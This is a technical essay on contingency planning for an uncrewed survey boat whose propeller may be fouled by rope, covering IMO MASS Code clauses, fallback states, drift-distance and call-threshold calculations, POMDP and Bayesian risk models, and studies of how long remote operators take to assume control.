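A symptom trigger starts the response when a reading changes, for example when motor temperature passes a limit. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles (2026)* describes software that automates the response after such a trigger. It compares the vehicle's behaviour with the plan, and when it detects a deviation, a large language model proposes new waypoints. A separate solver checks them before the vehicle follows them. In a simulation with locked steering and continuous measurement noise, the vehicle reached its recovery point without human help. The recovery would not have started if the deviation check had kept returning "normal".

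An exposure trigger starts the response when the boat reaches a place, time or condition in which the hazard is more likely or harder to detect, such as a fishing ground or sunset. The trigger depends on position, a clock or a forecast, so it works even if the hazard doesn't change any reading aboard. It can also be useful when the boat leaves a fishing ground, because a boat that has just crossed one is more likely to have rope on its propeller than one about to enter. A check at that point can find the rope before the next leg.

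An elapsed-time trigger starts a check when a set interval has passed since the last one. If the check reliably reveals the fault, the fault can go unnoticed for at most that interval plus the time the check takes.

An ambiguity trigger responds to a symptom with several plausible causes that call for different actions. *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles (2025)* includes a mission to map algal blooms, in which dense surface scum can obstruct a boat's propulsion. It also notes that abrupt slowing may indicate submerged obstacles that surface scans missed. If the boat has hit something under water, continuing could damage the hull. If it has pushed into scum, a person might want to back it out the way it came. The plan can treat unexplained slowing as the trigger and send the decision to a person if the software hasn't identified the cause within a fixed time.

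Faults without symptoms need triggers based on exposure or time, whatever software the boat carries. Suppose an alarm goes off falsely on 1 per cent of readings from a clean propeller. If a light rope fouls the propeller without changing the readings, the alarm will also go off on 1 per cent of them. Lowering the threshold raises both rates equally, so the alarm still can't distinguish a fouled propeller from a clean one. An ambiguity trigger also fails, because the readings contain nothing unusual to explain.

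The check that follows must add new evidence. An operator who opens the same display every hour and sees the same normal readings has not gained any. On the survey boat, a useful check could be to compare speeds on opposite courses at a fixed shaft speed, or to send someone to look. If no available check would reveal the fault, a timer is useless and the company has to restrict the operation instead.

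### Degraded state, fallback state, contingency plan

Clauses 8.3 to 8.5 of IMO's MASS Code set out a sequence for a vessel in trouble. If rope stops the autopilot from holding the survey boat's line, the boat is in a degraded state. If the motor then stalls, the boat should enter its fallback state, lying at anchor. If it leaves its operational envelope in a way that goes beyond the fallback state, perhaps because the anchor drags, the last step is to activate a contingency plan.

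In clause 8.5, "contingency plan" therefore means only the plan for when the fallback isn't enough. In clause 11.2.4, on the company's safety management system, IMO uses the same term for plans covering all expected emergencies, which is closer to everyday usage. An entry for rope would cover every step from the first check to the tow.

IMO's record form, which accompanies a ship's safety certificate, has two tables that could hold part of an entry. One pairs each fallback state's "conditions of entry" with a predefined response, and the other pairs each contingency plan's "conditions of activation" with predefined actions. The rest of the entry would have to go elsewhere, because neither table has a column for the information gap, the person who decides, or what happens if nobody answers, and both cover the ship as a whole rather than its individual functions.

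An information gap could be recorded in the Concept of Operations, the document that describes how the ship works and how people will run it. IACS, the international association of classification societies, argued in *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) that the draft records had too many fields and should refer to the Concept of Operations for details already given there. The adopted form contains the two tables, but referring to the Concept of Operations suits the longer entries that a gap requires.

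All three stages depend on a person or system detecting a deviation. If a rope goes undetected, the boat may pass through the degraded state and reach an unsafe one before the sequence begins. Two clauses seem to provide for that detection, so their wording is worth testing against a fault that no sensor shows.

Under clause 8.3.2.2, a system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain. IMO's definition of the domain includes the failure or degradation of components, so the domain can require that the propeller be clear, which the survey boat's autopilot can't confirm. The designer could remove that condition and define the domain only by wind, waves and current. The boat would then arguably comply with the clause's wording, but the change wouldn't make anyone safer.

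A better solution is to rewrite the requirement as a condition the boat can detect. "The propeller is clear" could become "a check has confirmed normal thrust within the past 45 minutes", which the boat can track with a clock. After 45 minutes without such a check, the autopilot would be outside its domain even if the propeller was clear, and that would be grounds for the software to call someone. IMO's examples of alerts include one for a critical system that is about to exceed its domain, so the alert could go out a few minutes early. This reading is an inference from the Code, and a national administration might reject it.

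Clause 24.2.8 calls for measures to detect machinery or electrical malfunctions or failures, so as to maintain safe operation. The word "measures" leaves room for a scheduled human check where no suitable sensor exists. But the clause doesn't make clear how early detection must happen. In IMO's terms, rope on the propeller is a fault but not yet a failure, and "malfunction" is undefined. A builder could argue that a sensor reporting a stalled motor satisfies the clause, although the boat has already lost thrust by then. The phrase about maintaining safe operation supports a stricter reading, that detection must come early enough for the boat to respond. A company that adopts this reading should record how early detection needs to be.

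### Classification rules

Classification societies can turn such goals into more detailed requirements. Vogler, Sames and colleagues of DNV write that early autonomous ships relied on broad guidelines and case-by-case qualification, with inconsistent interpretations of what safety required. DNV responded with a family of class notations called AROS, available since 1 January 2025. A notation on a ship's class certificate shows that the ship meets a particular set of rules.

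The marine surveyors' institute IIMS reports in *DNV launches family of class notations on autonomous shipping* that the AROS notations cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. They distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy, and whether control is aboard, ashore or shared. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* presents these as building blocks that designers can combine for different vessels. In Britain, the Society of Maritime Industries says its voluntary code aligns with Lloyd's Register's Unmanned Marine Systems Code.

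Dividing the rules by function makes requirements easier to assign, but rope involves two functions. Its cause concerns engineering, and its consequence, a boat drifting towards rocks, concerns navigation. If a vessel has a notation for only one of them, half of the entry could fall outside the survey. DNV also combines its functional requirements with risk assessment, so the company can raise the gap with the surveyor. The flag and coastal states still make the final decision on approval.

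### Fallbacks that do not need the propeller

A fallback is unreliable if it depends on the part that may have failed. Many autonomous boats respond to trouble by holding position or returning home. Both responses are sensible after a lost radio link, but they may fail when rope is caught on the only propeller, because both need propulsion.

| Fallback | What it needs | Available with rope on the only propeller? |
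|---|---|---|
| Hold position under power | Propeller, motor and a position fix | No |
| Return to harbour | Propeller and motor for the whole trip | No |
| Drift with the motor off | Enough room downwind | Yes, for a limited time |
| Anchor | Remote release, suitable depth and a seabed that holds | Usually |
| Tow | A recovery boat and weather in which it can work | Yes, once it arrives |

The survey vessel that caught nets in both main propellers off a dark coast survived because its bow thruster and anchor could work without them. IMCA reports that the crew stopped the propulsion and looked over the stern, then used the bow thruster to slow the drift until the vessel could anchor. The survey boat has no bow thruster, so if its propellers were fouled, it would have only its anchor to control its drift.

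IMO's rules on anchoring support this use. Clause 23.2.5 calls for anchoring arrangements that the ship or a remote operator can activate in a fallback state. IMO also calls for protective measures that are independent of each other and allow for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Rope caught in the propeller is such an event on a small boat that relies on its propeller for propulsion, steering and position-holding.

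If the survey boat carries 60 metres of anchor line and needs a length four times the water's depth to hold, it can anchor only in water up to 15 metres deep. If the motor stops in deeper water, the boat must first drift into the shallows, which may be uncomfortably close to the rocks. The seabed there may also be smooth rock, which an anchor may not grip. A company shouldn't count on the anchor until it has tested it on that stretch of coast in a wind like the one it expects.

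### How far from a downwind shore

If the anchor might not hold, the boat needs enough distance from the shore for help to reach it first. The required distance D is the drift speed v multiplied by all the time before a recovery boat has control:

D = v × (t_detect + t_decide + t_arrive)

Suppose wind and current together would carry the boat towards the shore at 1 knot. The fault goes undetected for one hour, and it takes another four to decide what to do and get a recovery boat there. In that time the boat would drift 1 × (1 + 4), or 5 nautical miles.

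| Case | Drift speed | Time undetected | Decision and arrival | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 knot | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5 nautical miles |
| Faster detection | 1 knot | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 4.2 nautical miles |
| Recovery boat on standby | 1 knot | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 2.5 nautical miles |
| Stronger wind | 2 knots | 1 hour | 4 hours | 10 nautical miles |

In this example, detecting the fault 50 minutes sooner reduces the distance by less than a mile, while stationing the recovery boat nearby halves it. An expensive detector would therefore be a poor purchase if the boat remained four hours away.

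The formula counts the whole first hour as drift, which is a cautious assumption because a boat with a light rope on its propeller usually keeps moving along its line. The boat would drift for the full hour if it lost thrust while the radio link was down or while it waited with its motor off. However, the formula includes no time for securing a tow and assumes that the drift speed stays constant. The company should measure from the point on the route closest to the shore, and repeat the calculation if the forecast wind changes.

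The decision can take longer than planners expect, even with a crew aboard. ATSB (2025), Australia's transport accident investigator, examined an emergency on a ship near Port Kembla, New South Wales. The ship's managers advised the master on engineering but not on notifying the authorities, which probably led him to delay his report to the port's vessel traffic service. The service then failed to forward the report promptly to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority. These delays made the tugs late, and the master had to use both anchors to keep the ship from stranding. An operator ashore depends on a similar chain of calls, so the entry should give the first number to call and let the operator call it before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

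The arrival time must also be for a boat that the company can rely on to come. CHIRP cites an IMO decision that state-funded rescue services don't have to recover unmanned vessels. A lifeboat might still help, but the plan can't depend on it. The company needs its own recovery boat or a contract for one, with an arrival time that holds in the weather when the survey boat is likely to need help.

### Two complete entries

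The entries below are for the survey boat on a route at least 5 nautical miles from any downwind shore. All the times and limits are illustrative. The second entry uses the invented trial results for the forward camera and a distance of 20 metres for the boat to react and stop from four knots.

| Field | Rope or net on the propeller | Pot buoy after sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Run survey lines at four knots | Run survey lines inside a fishing ground |
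| Gap | No sensor reports rope; motor current and GPS speed may look normal or have other explanations | At dusk the camera detects buoys at 15 metres, which is too late at four knots |
| Consequence | The motor stops and the boat drifts towards the shore at about 1 knot | A pot line fouls the propeller, and the fishing crew may lose its gear |
| Trigger | Time: 45 minutes since the last check. Exposure: leaving a fishing ground. Ambiguity: half a knot slower than predicted for two minutes, with no known cause. Symptom: high motor temperature or a stall | Exposure: one hour before sunset, if the boat is still in the fishing ground |
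| Who decides | Remote operator; after a stall or temperature alarm, the software acts at once | Remote operator |
| Action | Fix the shaft speed and compare GPS speed on two opposite lines with the clean-propeller figure. If the boat is slow both ways, or the result is unclear, stop the motor, anchor if the depth allows and call the recovery boat. After an alarm, skip the comparison. Resume only when someone has seen a clear propeller | Leave the ground before sunset by the route that the planner marked as clear. If the boat is late, slow it to two knots. Return after sunrise |
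| Time allowed | Five minutes to start the check and 15 to finish it | 10 minutes |
| If nobody answers | After five minutes, the alert goes to the master. After 15, the software heads for the nearest anchorage at low speed. If progress falls short, it stops the motor and anchors or drifts | The software ends the survey and takes the boat out by the marked route |

The times in the first entry have to agree with the drift calculation. A rope that catches just after one check can go unnoticed for 45 minutes, and the next check may take another 15. The 5-mile distance is based on this total of one hour. If the company lengthened the interval to 90 minutes to save the operator's time, it would also have to move the survey lines three-quarters of a mile further out.

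When nobody answers a routine check, there is no evidence that anything is wrong, so the software uses the propeller first. If the boat then fails to make progress, it still has its anchor and enough room to drift. A stall is evidence that the propeller may not work, so in that case the software uses the anchor first. The alert to the recovery boat should have a separate link in case the main radio link is down. For its own uncrewed surface vessels, NOAA (2025), the American ocean and weather agency, recommends several means of communication and a device that transmits and records position, where practicable.

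NOAA also wants lookout technology that suits the expected environment and traffic. The survey boat's camera meets that standard at noon but not at dusk, so the second entry restricts the operation instead of asking the operator to watch the same camera more carefully. The operator has 10 minutes to answer and the marked route out takes at most 40, so the boat should be clear 10 minutes before sunset. If it is late, slowing to two knots still helps. At that speed the boat travels about five metres while it reacts and needs less than 10 to stop, which is within the 15 metres at which the camera detects a buoy at dusk. This margin can't be assumed in full darkness unless trials show that the camera still works then.

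The software may use the propeller to leave the fishing ground, since nothing yet suggests a fault. Once the boat is out, the first entry's exposure trigger starts a propeller check, in case the boat has picked up a line from a buoy that the camera missed.

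## Calculating when to call the operator

The contingency plan for rope has the operator check the propeller every 45 minutes. A shorter interval would take more of the operator's time, and a longer one would leave a rope undiscovered for longer. Decision theory offers a way to choose the interval by comparing the cost of a call with the chance that it prevents a loss. All the rates, costs and probabilities for the survey boat are illustrative, because nobody appears to have published measured values for a boat of this kind.

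### The call threshold

Let p be the probability that there is rope on the propeller. If there is, the company expects to lose L₀ without a call and L₁ with one. The call costs C whether or not there is rope. Calling is cheaper on average when

pL₁ + C < pL₀

which rearranges to

p > C / (L₀ − L₁)

The difference L₀ − L₁ is the avertable loss. Suppose an undiscovered rope would cost the company £25,000 on average, mostly through damage on the rocks, while a rope the operator finds in time would cost £5,000 for a tow and repairs. The avertable loss is £20,000. If a call costs £200 in operator time and lost survey work, the threshold is 200 ÷ 20,000, or 1 per cent. The software should therefore call when the probability of a rope is above 1 per cent, even if the propeller is almost certainly clear.

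If the operator's check would find only half of all ropes, the avertable loss halves and the threshold doubles to 2 per cent. The avertable loss also changes along the route. In open water with a recovery boat close by, it might be only £2,000, which gives a threshold of 10 per cent. It can also be low very close to the rocks, because help would arrive too late to save the boat, so the call has to come earlier.

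*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a method that makes a similar comparison repeatedly during a task. It weighs the expected future costs of autonomous and human control, including the cost of switching between them. It also models how readily the operator overrides the software, so an alert operator takes over at a smaller cost advantage than a tired or trusting one. However, when a fault is hidden, even an alert operator sees no sign that an override is needed.

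### What silence is worth

If no sensor responds to a fault, the absence of an alarm says nothing about it. The probability of rope simply grows with the time since somebody last confirmed that the propeller was clear. If ropes foul the propeller at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability after t hours is

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

At a rate of 0.002 per hour, or one fouling in 500 hours, the probability of a fouling reaches 1 per cent after about 5 hours. In a fishing area with ten times that rate, it reaches 1 per cent after about half an hour.

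When a boat moves between the two areas, its software can count each minute in the fishing area as ten. Two hours in open water followed by 20 minutes in the fishing area count as 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is just over the limit. The software needs only a clock, the boat's position and a chart of the fishing area to keep this count.

### How often to check

The threshold comes from comparing calling the operator now with never calling. This comparison suits a last chance to act, such as the moment before the boat passes upwind of rocks. On a long survey, the operator can also check later, so the only harm from waiting is what a rope might do in the meantime.

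Suppose a hidden rope has a one-in-five chance each hour of causing the £20,000 loss, so that its expected cost, h, is £4,000 an hour. If the operator checks every T hours and each check finds any rope, the checks cost C/T per hour. A rope catches halfway through an interval on average, so ropes add about λhT/2 per hour. The total is lowest when

T = √(2C / λh)

This gives an interval of about 7 hours in open water and 2.2 hours in the fishing area. The rate is ten times higher in the fishing area, but the interval is only about three times shorter because frequent checks are expensive. Half-hourly checks there would cost about £420 an hour in total, against £180 for checks every 2.2 hours. But a longer interval also means keeping the boat further from a downwind shore, so the choice can't be based on cost alone.

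### Alarms and silent readings

An indirect measurement, such as propeller torque, changes the calculation. Suppose a torque alarm detects 80 per cent of ropes and also sounds on 5 per cent of readings from a clear propeller. The company would have to establish these rates in trials. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 cases in which the probability of rope was 1 per cent before the reading.

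| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope on the propeller | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clear propeller | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |
| Probability of rope | 14% | 0.2% | 1% |

About six in seven alarms are false, but the expected avertable loss after an alarm is still about £2,800, 14 times the cost of a call. A reading without an alarm lowers the probability to 0.2 per cent. The probability then takes about four hours to climb back to 1 per cent in open water, or 24 minutes in the fishing area.

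The meaning of an alarm also depends on the time since the last check. In open water, rope is so unlikely during the first 19 minutes after a check has shown a clear propeller that the probability of rope stays below 1 per cent even after an alarm. In the fishing area, this period lasts less than two minutes.

The calculation can be repeated for every silent reading only if each reading has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching the rope. Three silent readings in a row would then lower the probability from 1 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. But an alarm that misses a light rope at noon will probably miss the same rope a minute later, because the rope, the sensor and the threshold have not changed.

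Suppose that the heaviest four-fifths of ropes always set off the alarm and the lightest fifth produce the same readings as a clear propeller. The first silent reading rules out the heavier ropes and lowers the probability that a rope is caught to 0.2 per cent. Later silent readings don't lower it further, and new light ropes can still catch. Even if the alarm never sounds, the probability reaches 1 per cent about 25 hours after the last check, or after two and a half hours in the fishing area. Software that treated hourly readings in open water as independent would calculate a probability that never rose above about 0.25 per cent, so it would never call the operator.

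### Planning when the true state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for choosing actions when nobody can observe the true state directly. A designer has to specify:

- the possible states, such as a clear propeller, light rope, heavy rope and a stalled motor
- the actions, such as carrying on, inspecting, asking the operator or anchoring
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another
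- the observations, such as an alarm or a silent reading, and their probability in each state
- a reward or cost for each outcome, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Since the true state is hidden, the software keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every state. After action a and observation o, it updates the belief:

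b′(s′) = η O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum uses the transition probabilities T to predict the probability of each new state s′. O is the probability of seeing o in that state, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1. If the probability of rope starts at 0.8 per cent, another hour in open water raises it to about 1 per cent, and a silent reading then lowers it to 0.2 per cent. Making light rope a separate state stops the software from treating repeated silent readings as independent evidence.

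An action can be worth taking solely because it improves the belief. Suppose comparing the boat's speed on opposite courses costs £50, detects 90 per cent of ropes and has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, assuming that a call averts the whole £20,000 loss. "Inspect" means making the comparison and calling only if it indicates a rope.

| Probability of rope | Carry on | Inspect | Ask the operator |
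|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £40 | £74 | £200 |
| 1% | £200 | £92 | £200 |
| 14% | £2,800 | £372 | £200 |

Expected loss is lowest if the boat carries on when the probability of a rope is below about 0.4 per cent, inspects when it is between 0.4 and 6 per cent, and calls the operator when it is above 6 per cent. Without the option to inspect, there was a single threshold of 1 per cent. After an alarm, the boat should call at once, because a rope is now fairly likely and the inspection could miss it.

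### The Delft study of an inland vessel

In *A POMDP model-based online risk mitigation method for autonomous inland vessels*, Dhyani, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of model to a vessel on a confined waterway. They assumed that an operator would respond when the software requested help. The model's states include departing from the planned path, coming too close to an obstacle, entering shallow water, and recovering with or without human help. The software can choose among six recovery actions: limp home, switch to fault-tolerant control, hold position, request human supervision, move away from the quay and other vessels, or slow down.

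Dhyani and colleagues tested one scenario, in which the satellite positioning sensor develops a fault in rough weather and moderate traffic. A Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of one factor from others linked to it, combines six inputs into broader risks. It assigns a risk of 0.9 to both the unreliable sensor and the rough weather, then multiplies the two values to get a 0.81 risk of poor position measurements. This is questionable because adding bad weather to a bad sensor lowers the risk. If either problem alone could spoil the measurements and the two were independent, the risk would be 0.99. The team then used its own judgement to turn the network's results into transition probabilities.

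The software initially assigned a 90 per cent probability to the vessel having left its path, and 5 per cent of its observations were false. It chose actions using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many random futures and concentrates on the actions that turn out best. The tests produced 15 sequences of actions, all of which started with fault-tolerant control and ended safely. Fault-tolerant control worked immediately in ten. In four, the vessel entered shallow water and slowed down, and in one it came too close to an obstacle and held position.

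The software never called the operator. At the start, the model did not include that action, and later the rewards favored other actions. The expected rewards in the table follow from the study's figures, with a reward of −10 for failure in every row.

| Situation | Action | Chance of success | Reward for success | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close to an obstacle | Hold position | 90% | 5 | 3.5 |
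| Too close to an obstacle | Ask for a human | 95% | 3 | 2.35 |
| Too close to an obstacle | Move away | 75% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Shallow water | Slow down | 85% | 10 | 7 |
| Shallow water | Ask for a human | 95% | 3 | 2.35 |

Asking has the highest chance of success in both situations, but Dhyani and colleagues gave it a low reward to discourage relying too much on people. Raising that reward from 3 to just over 4.2 would make asking the best choice near an obstacle. A company using such a model should base the rewards on real costs, since a small change in a reward can decide whether anyone gets a call.

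The perfect safety record is weak evidence because, under the model's probabilities, the five second actions had a 47 per cent chance of all succeeding. The study also did not compare its method with a simpler one, such as always holding position when a sensor fails. The model allows for uncertainty about the vessel's state, but a monitoring system has already diagnosed the sensor fault before the scenario begins, and a vessel that meets a rope would have no such diagnosis.

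### Risk models that run during the voyage

An online risk model recalculates risk as conditions change. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues showed how to build one by turning the results of STPA, the analysis of unsafe commands, into a Bayesian network. The network's inputs are the causes of the scenarios behind each unsafe command. These causes feed into the scenarios, the scenarios into the unsafe commands, and the unsafe commands into the hazard, which is the final node.

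The example concerns an autonomous ship whose software plans a path too close to an obstacle. In one of the example's seven scenarios, the ship fails to detect the obstacle at all. The inputs for this scenario are traffic density, the speeds of the ship and the obstacle, and the reliability of obstacle detection, which the analyst rates low, medium or high. A company could represent a known blind spot at night by lowering this rating after sunset.

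A fouled propeller would affect a different input, the ship's own manoeuvrability, which is either adequate or inadequate. No sensor on the survey boat can determine which, but a Bayesian network can accept a probability in place of a definite value. The company could therefore enter 99 per cent "adequate" and lower the figure with each hour since the last check. If it entered "adequate" because no alarm had sounded, it would be ignoring faults that its sensors cannot detect. Utne and colleagues require that the system can observe the causes of a hazard during operation, which encourages designers to leave out causes like rope around the propeller. They did not fill in the network's probabilities or test how sensitive its results were.

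Later projects connected such models to a ship's controls. Johansen and Utne (2022), in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, used risk as one of the measures for controlling the ship, and Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, presented a method for designing and verifying the control system. *Development of risk indicators for losing navigational control of autonomous ships* applied a Bayesian network to an autonomous passenger ferry in trial operation. The critical indicators it identified were strong wind, battery health, transmission delay and the share of lost data packets. Delay and packet loss show how much information fails to reach the shore in time, but they can't reveal a fault that no sensor reported.

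Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, used a Bayesian network to choose a route. Their software builds a branching tree of possible paths and calculates the risk of collision and grounding at points along each branch. It gives five levels of severity weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, so one catastrophic outcome counts as much as four critical ones. For each type of accident, the average weight divided by 256 gives a risk score r, and the software combines the two scores:

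r = 1 − (1 − r_collision)(1 − r_grounding)

For example, a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic collision scores 0.02 and a 10 per cent chance of a critical grounding scores 0.025, which combine to about 0.045. The software rejects any stretch of path on which a sampled point scores above 0.15, even if the average score is low. In a simulated entry to Kristiansund harbour, Norway, each calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds, fast enough for the software to build a tree of about 1,640 positions in the 16.7 seconds before the vessel needed a new plan.

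The planner needs inputs that it can calculate for every point on the map. The likelihood of meeting fishing gear could be one, but rope already caught on the propeller moves with the boat, so it has no fixed position on the map. Since the planner tracks travel time, a designer could add the time since the last check as an input. The published version assumes that the vessel keeps a constant speed and can stop and turn on the spot, but neither assumption is safe with a fouled propeller.

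Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate their network against accident data. They explain that its probabilities compare one place with another and are not accident frequencies. A company can use them to choose between two routes, but it can't use them in the call threshold, which needs real probabilities. The network also doesn't represent the uncertainty in the judgements it is based on.

| Work | Missing information it represents | What it takes as known |
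|---|---|---|
| Dhyani and colleagues | False observations and uncertainty about the vessel's state | The sensor fault and how well each recovery action works |
| Utne and colleagues | Unreliable detection, tracking and position estimates | Which causes matter and how to rate them |
| *Development of risk indicators for losing navigational control of autonomous ships* | Delayed and lost data | The state of each indicator |
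| Gezer and colleagues | Uncertainty about whether an accident will occur and how severe it will be | Inputs at every point, constant speeds and a working propeller |

### When the failure rates are unknown

One objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the rates to put into them, so a threshold of exactly 1 per cent can suggest precision that the calculations don't have. Small uncrewed vessels have few recorded operating hours, and they differ in their propellers, their routes and the fishing gear around them. Even if a boat runs for 1,000 hours without a fouling, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.003 per hour, which is above the 0.002 in the example. The record may also leave out light ropes that fell off before anyone noticed them.

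Underwater vehicles have a longer history, but researchers face the same problem there. In *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*, Thieme and Utne used a Bayesian network to model how operators and an autonomous underwater vehicle work together. Few investigation reports on lost vehicles were available, so they based the network on published research and estimated how strongly each factor influences the others. They had limited means of validating it against data. Their main finding was that better training, more experienced operators and more reliable vehicles improve performance the most. A ranking like this can be correct even when the individual probabilities are far off, but a threshold for calling the operator depends on their actual values.

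Zhang and colleagues point out that neither STPA nor Bayesian networks need large historical datasets. An analyst can therefore build a model without much data, but the model's probabilities may be inaccurate.

Replacing each guess with a range is more useful because it shows whether the decision changes. The table gives the time until the probability of rope reaches the call threshold, with the cost of a call fixed at £200.

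| Fouling rate | Avertable loss of £5,000 | Avertable loss of £20,000 | Avertable loss of £80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2,000 hours | 82 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| One in 500 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| One in 50 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 8 minutes |

On an eight-hour survey, three of the nine combinations require no checks, while one requires a check every eight minutes. Doubling the fouling rate has almost the same effect as doubling the avertable loss, so the company most needs to learn more about whichever has the wider range. Here that is the fouling rate, which varies by a factor of 40, compared with 16 for the loss. Asking local fishing crews how often they clear rope from their propellers might help more than a careful estimate of repair costs.

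Errors also matter less in the formula for regular checks than in the threshold. If the company assumes a quarter of the true rate, the interval is twice as long as it should be, but the average cost rises by only 25 per cent. That is little reassurance to a company that would go bankrupt if it lost one boat, and it doesn't justify a longer interval where a drifting boat could injure someone.

In those cases the company can set a conservative fixed rule, based on the highest rate and loss it considers plausible. Such a rule still implies a rate. With a threshold of 1 per cent, checking every 45 minutes makes sense if ropes foul the propeller about once in 75 hours, and checking every ten minutes makes sense if they foul it about once in 17 hours. If local crews find rope far less often than once in 17 hours, the ten-minute check is probably excessive.

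A fixed interval leads to some unnecessary checks in quiet water, but an operator can remember it and an auditor can confirm that the operator followed it. It also prevents anyone from lowering the assumed rate on a busy day to avoid a call. The company can do the calculation ashore before the season, choose the shorter interval where the answer is uncertain, and write only the result into the plan.

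## What happens when the remote operator takes over

Calling the operator protects the boat only if the operator can find out what is wrong and respond in time. Researchers have studied how quickly people take control of a vessel, mostly in situations where the danger was visible to them. Rope around a propeller doesn't show on a screen ashore, so an operator may take over promptly and still have no more information than the software had.

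### Five steps and a deadline

A takeover has five steps: detecting the problem, alerting the operator, understanding the situation, deciding what to do and carrying it out. It succeeds only if

t_detect + t_alert + t_understand + t_decide + t_act < t_available

Here t_available is the time from the start of the hazard until nobody can prevent the harm. The action includes the boat's response, so an order to anchor isn't complete until the anchor holds.

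Suppose a survey boat is working 400 metres upwind of a reef, much closer than the contingency plan for rope allows, and would drift at one knot with its motor stopped. The table compares the case where the motor has already stalled with the case where a light rope will take 30 minutes to tighten and stall it. The times are illustrative.

| Step | Motor has stalled | Light rope, normal readings |
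|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 seconds | Up to 60 minutes, at the end of the next scheduled check |
| Alert | 10 seconds | None, because the operator runs the check |
| Understanding | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Decision | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Action | 3 minutes to anchor | 3 minutes to anchor |
| Total | About 7 minutes | Up to 67 minutes |
| Deadline | 13 minutes, when the boat reaches the reef | 30 minutes, when the motor stalls |

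The operator can deal with the stall with about six minutes to spare, but may miss the deadline for the light rope by more than half an hour. Understanding the problem in 20 seconds instead of three minutes would hardly help with the rope. Only earlier detection would help much, but most takeover experiments leave out detection because they begin when the danger is already visible.

### How long people take

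Someone who hasn't been watching usually needs minutes to take over. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners in 2025 about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. Before such a call, the captain has not been involved in running the ship, much like a remote operator who is doing other work while an autonomous vessel runs itself.

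The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Captains with more experience did not report shorter times.

For their most stressful calls, the captains recalled taking 3.1 minutes on average, with 8.1 minutes available. These averages leave a margin of five minutes, but they don't show how often a slow response coincided with a short deadline. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time.

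These figures come from the memories of a small group of volunteers, and they include the walk to the bridge. A remote operator already at a console would skip the walk but would lack the colleague who explained the problem to the captains, and might have only a software alarm to go on. Of 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective. Only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective, and 11 rated them as ineffective.

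Wróbel and colleagues contrast their results with two studies that they say suggest a person already in the control room needs "around or more than 20 seconds" to take over. One is an experiment by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels. The other is *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024), where 20 seconds was a deadline the researchers set, not a takeover time they measured.

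Cheng and colleagues recruited 16 qualified navigators and 16 regular video game players to supervise, from a console, a simulated version of milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry stopped by itself to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second boat. Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds to take control before the collision. They supervised one ferry in light traffic or three in heavier traffic, and an on-screen request to take over appeared in only some trials.

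| Ferries supervised | Request to take over | In time with 20 seconds available | In time with 60 seconds available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Three | No | 0% | 100% |

All the percentages are multiples of 25, which suggests that each combination had only a few trials. If each had four, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 50 per cent. The benefit of a longer deadline is better supported, because it doesn't depend on any single row. The navigators performed no better than the gamers.

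Some participants took over in time but did not do it well. For a takeover to count as adequate, both boats also had to be more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and one of the boats. Cheng and colleagues used a statistical model of the results to estimate that the chance of an adequate takeover was 69 per cent with 60 seconds available and 20 per cent with 20 seconds. In three sessions, the ferry collided after the participant had taken control.

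A survey company should therefore allow its operator more than 20 seconds. Even a minute is optimistic, since the participants were already watching the screen and knew their job was to intervene. If the operator may be doing other work, the captains' slowest emergency estimate of 10 minutes is a safer starting point than their average. A boat at four knots covers about 1,200 metres in that time, so the software aboard must be able to start the fallback by itself.

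### Boredom, false calls and several vessels

People are poor supervisors of systems that rarely need intervention. Wróbel and colleagues explain that the mind drifts away from a task that doesn't require constant interaction, and the supervisor's understanding of the situation fades. A supervisor whose attention has drifted can't return to full control instantly.

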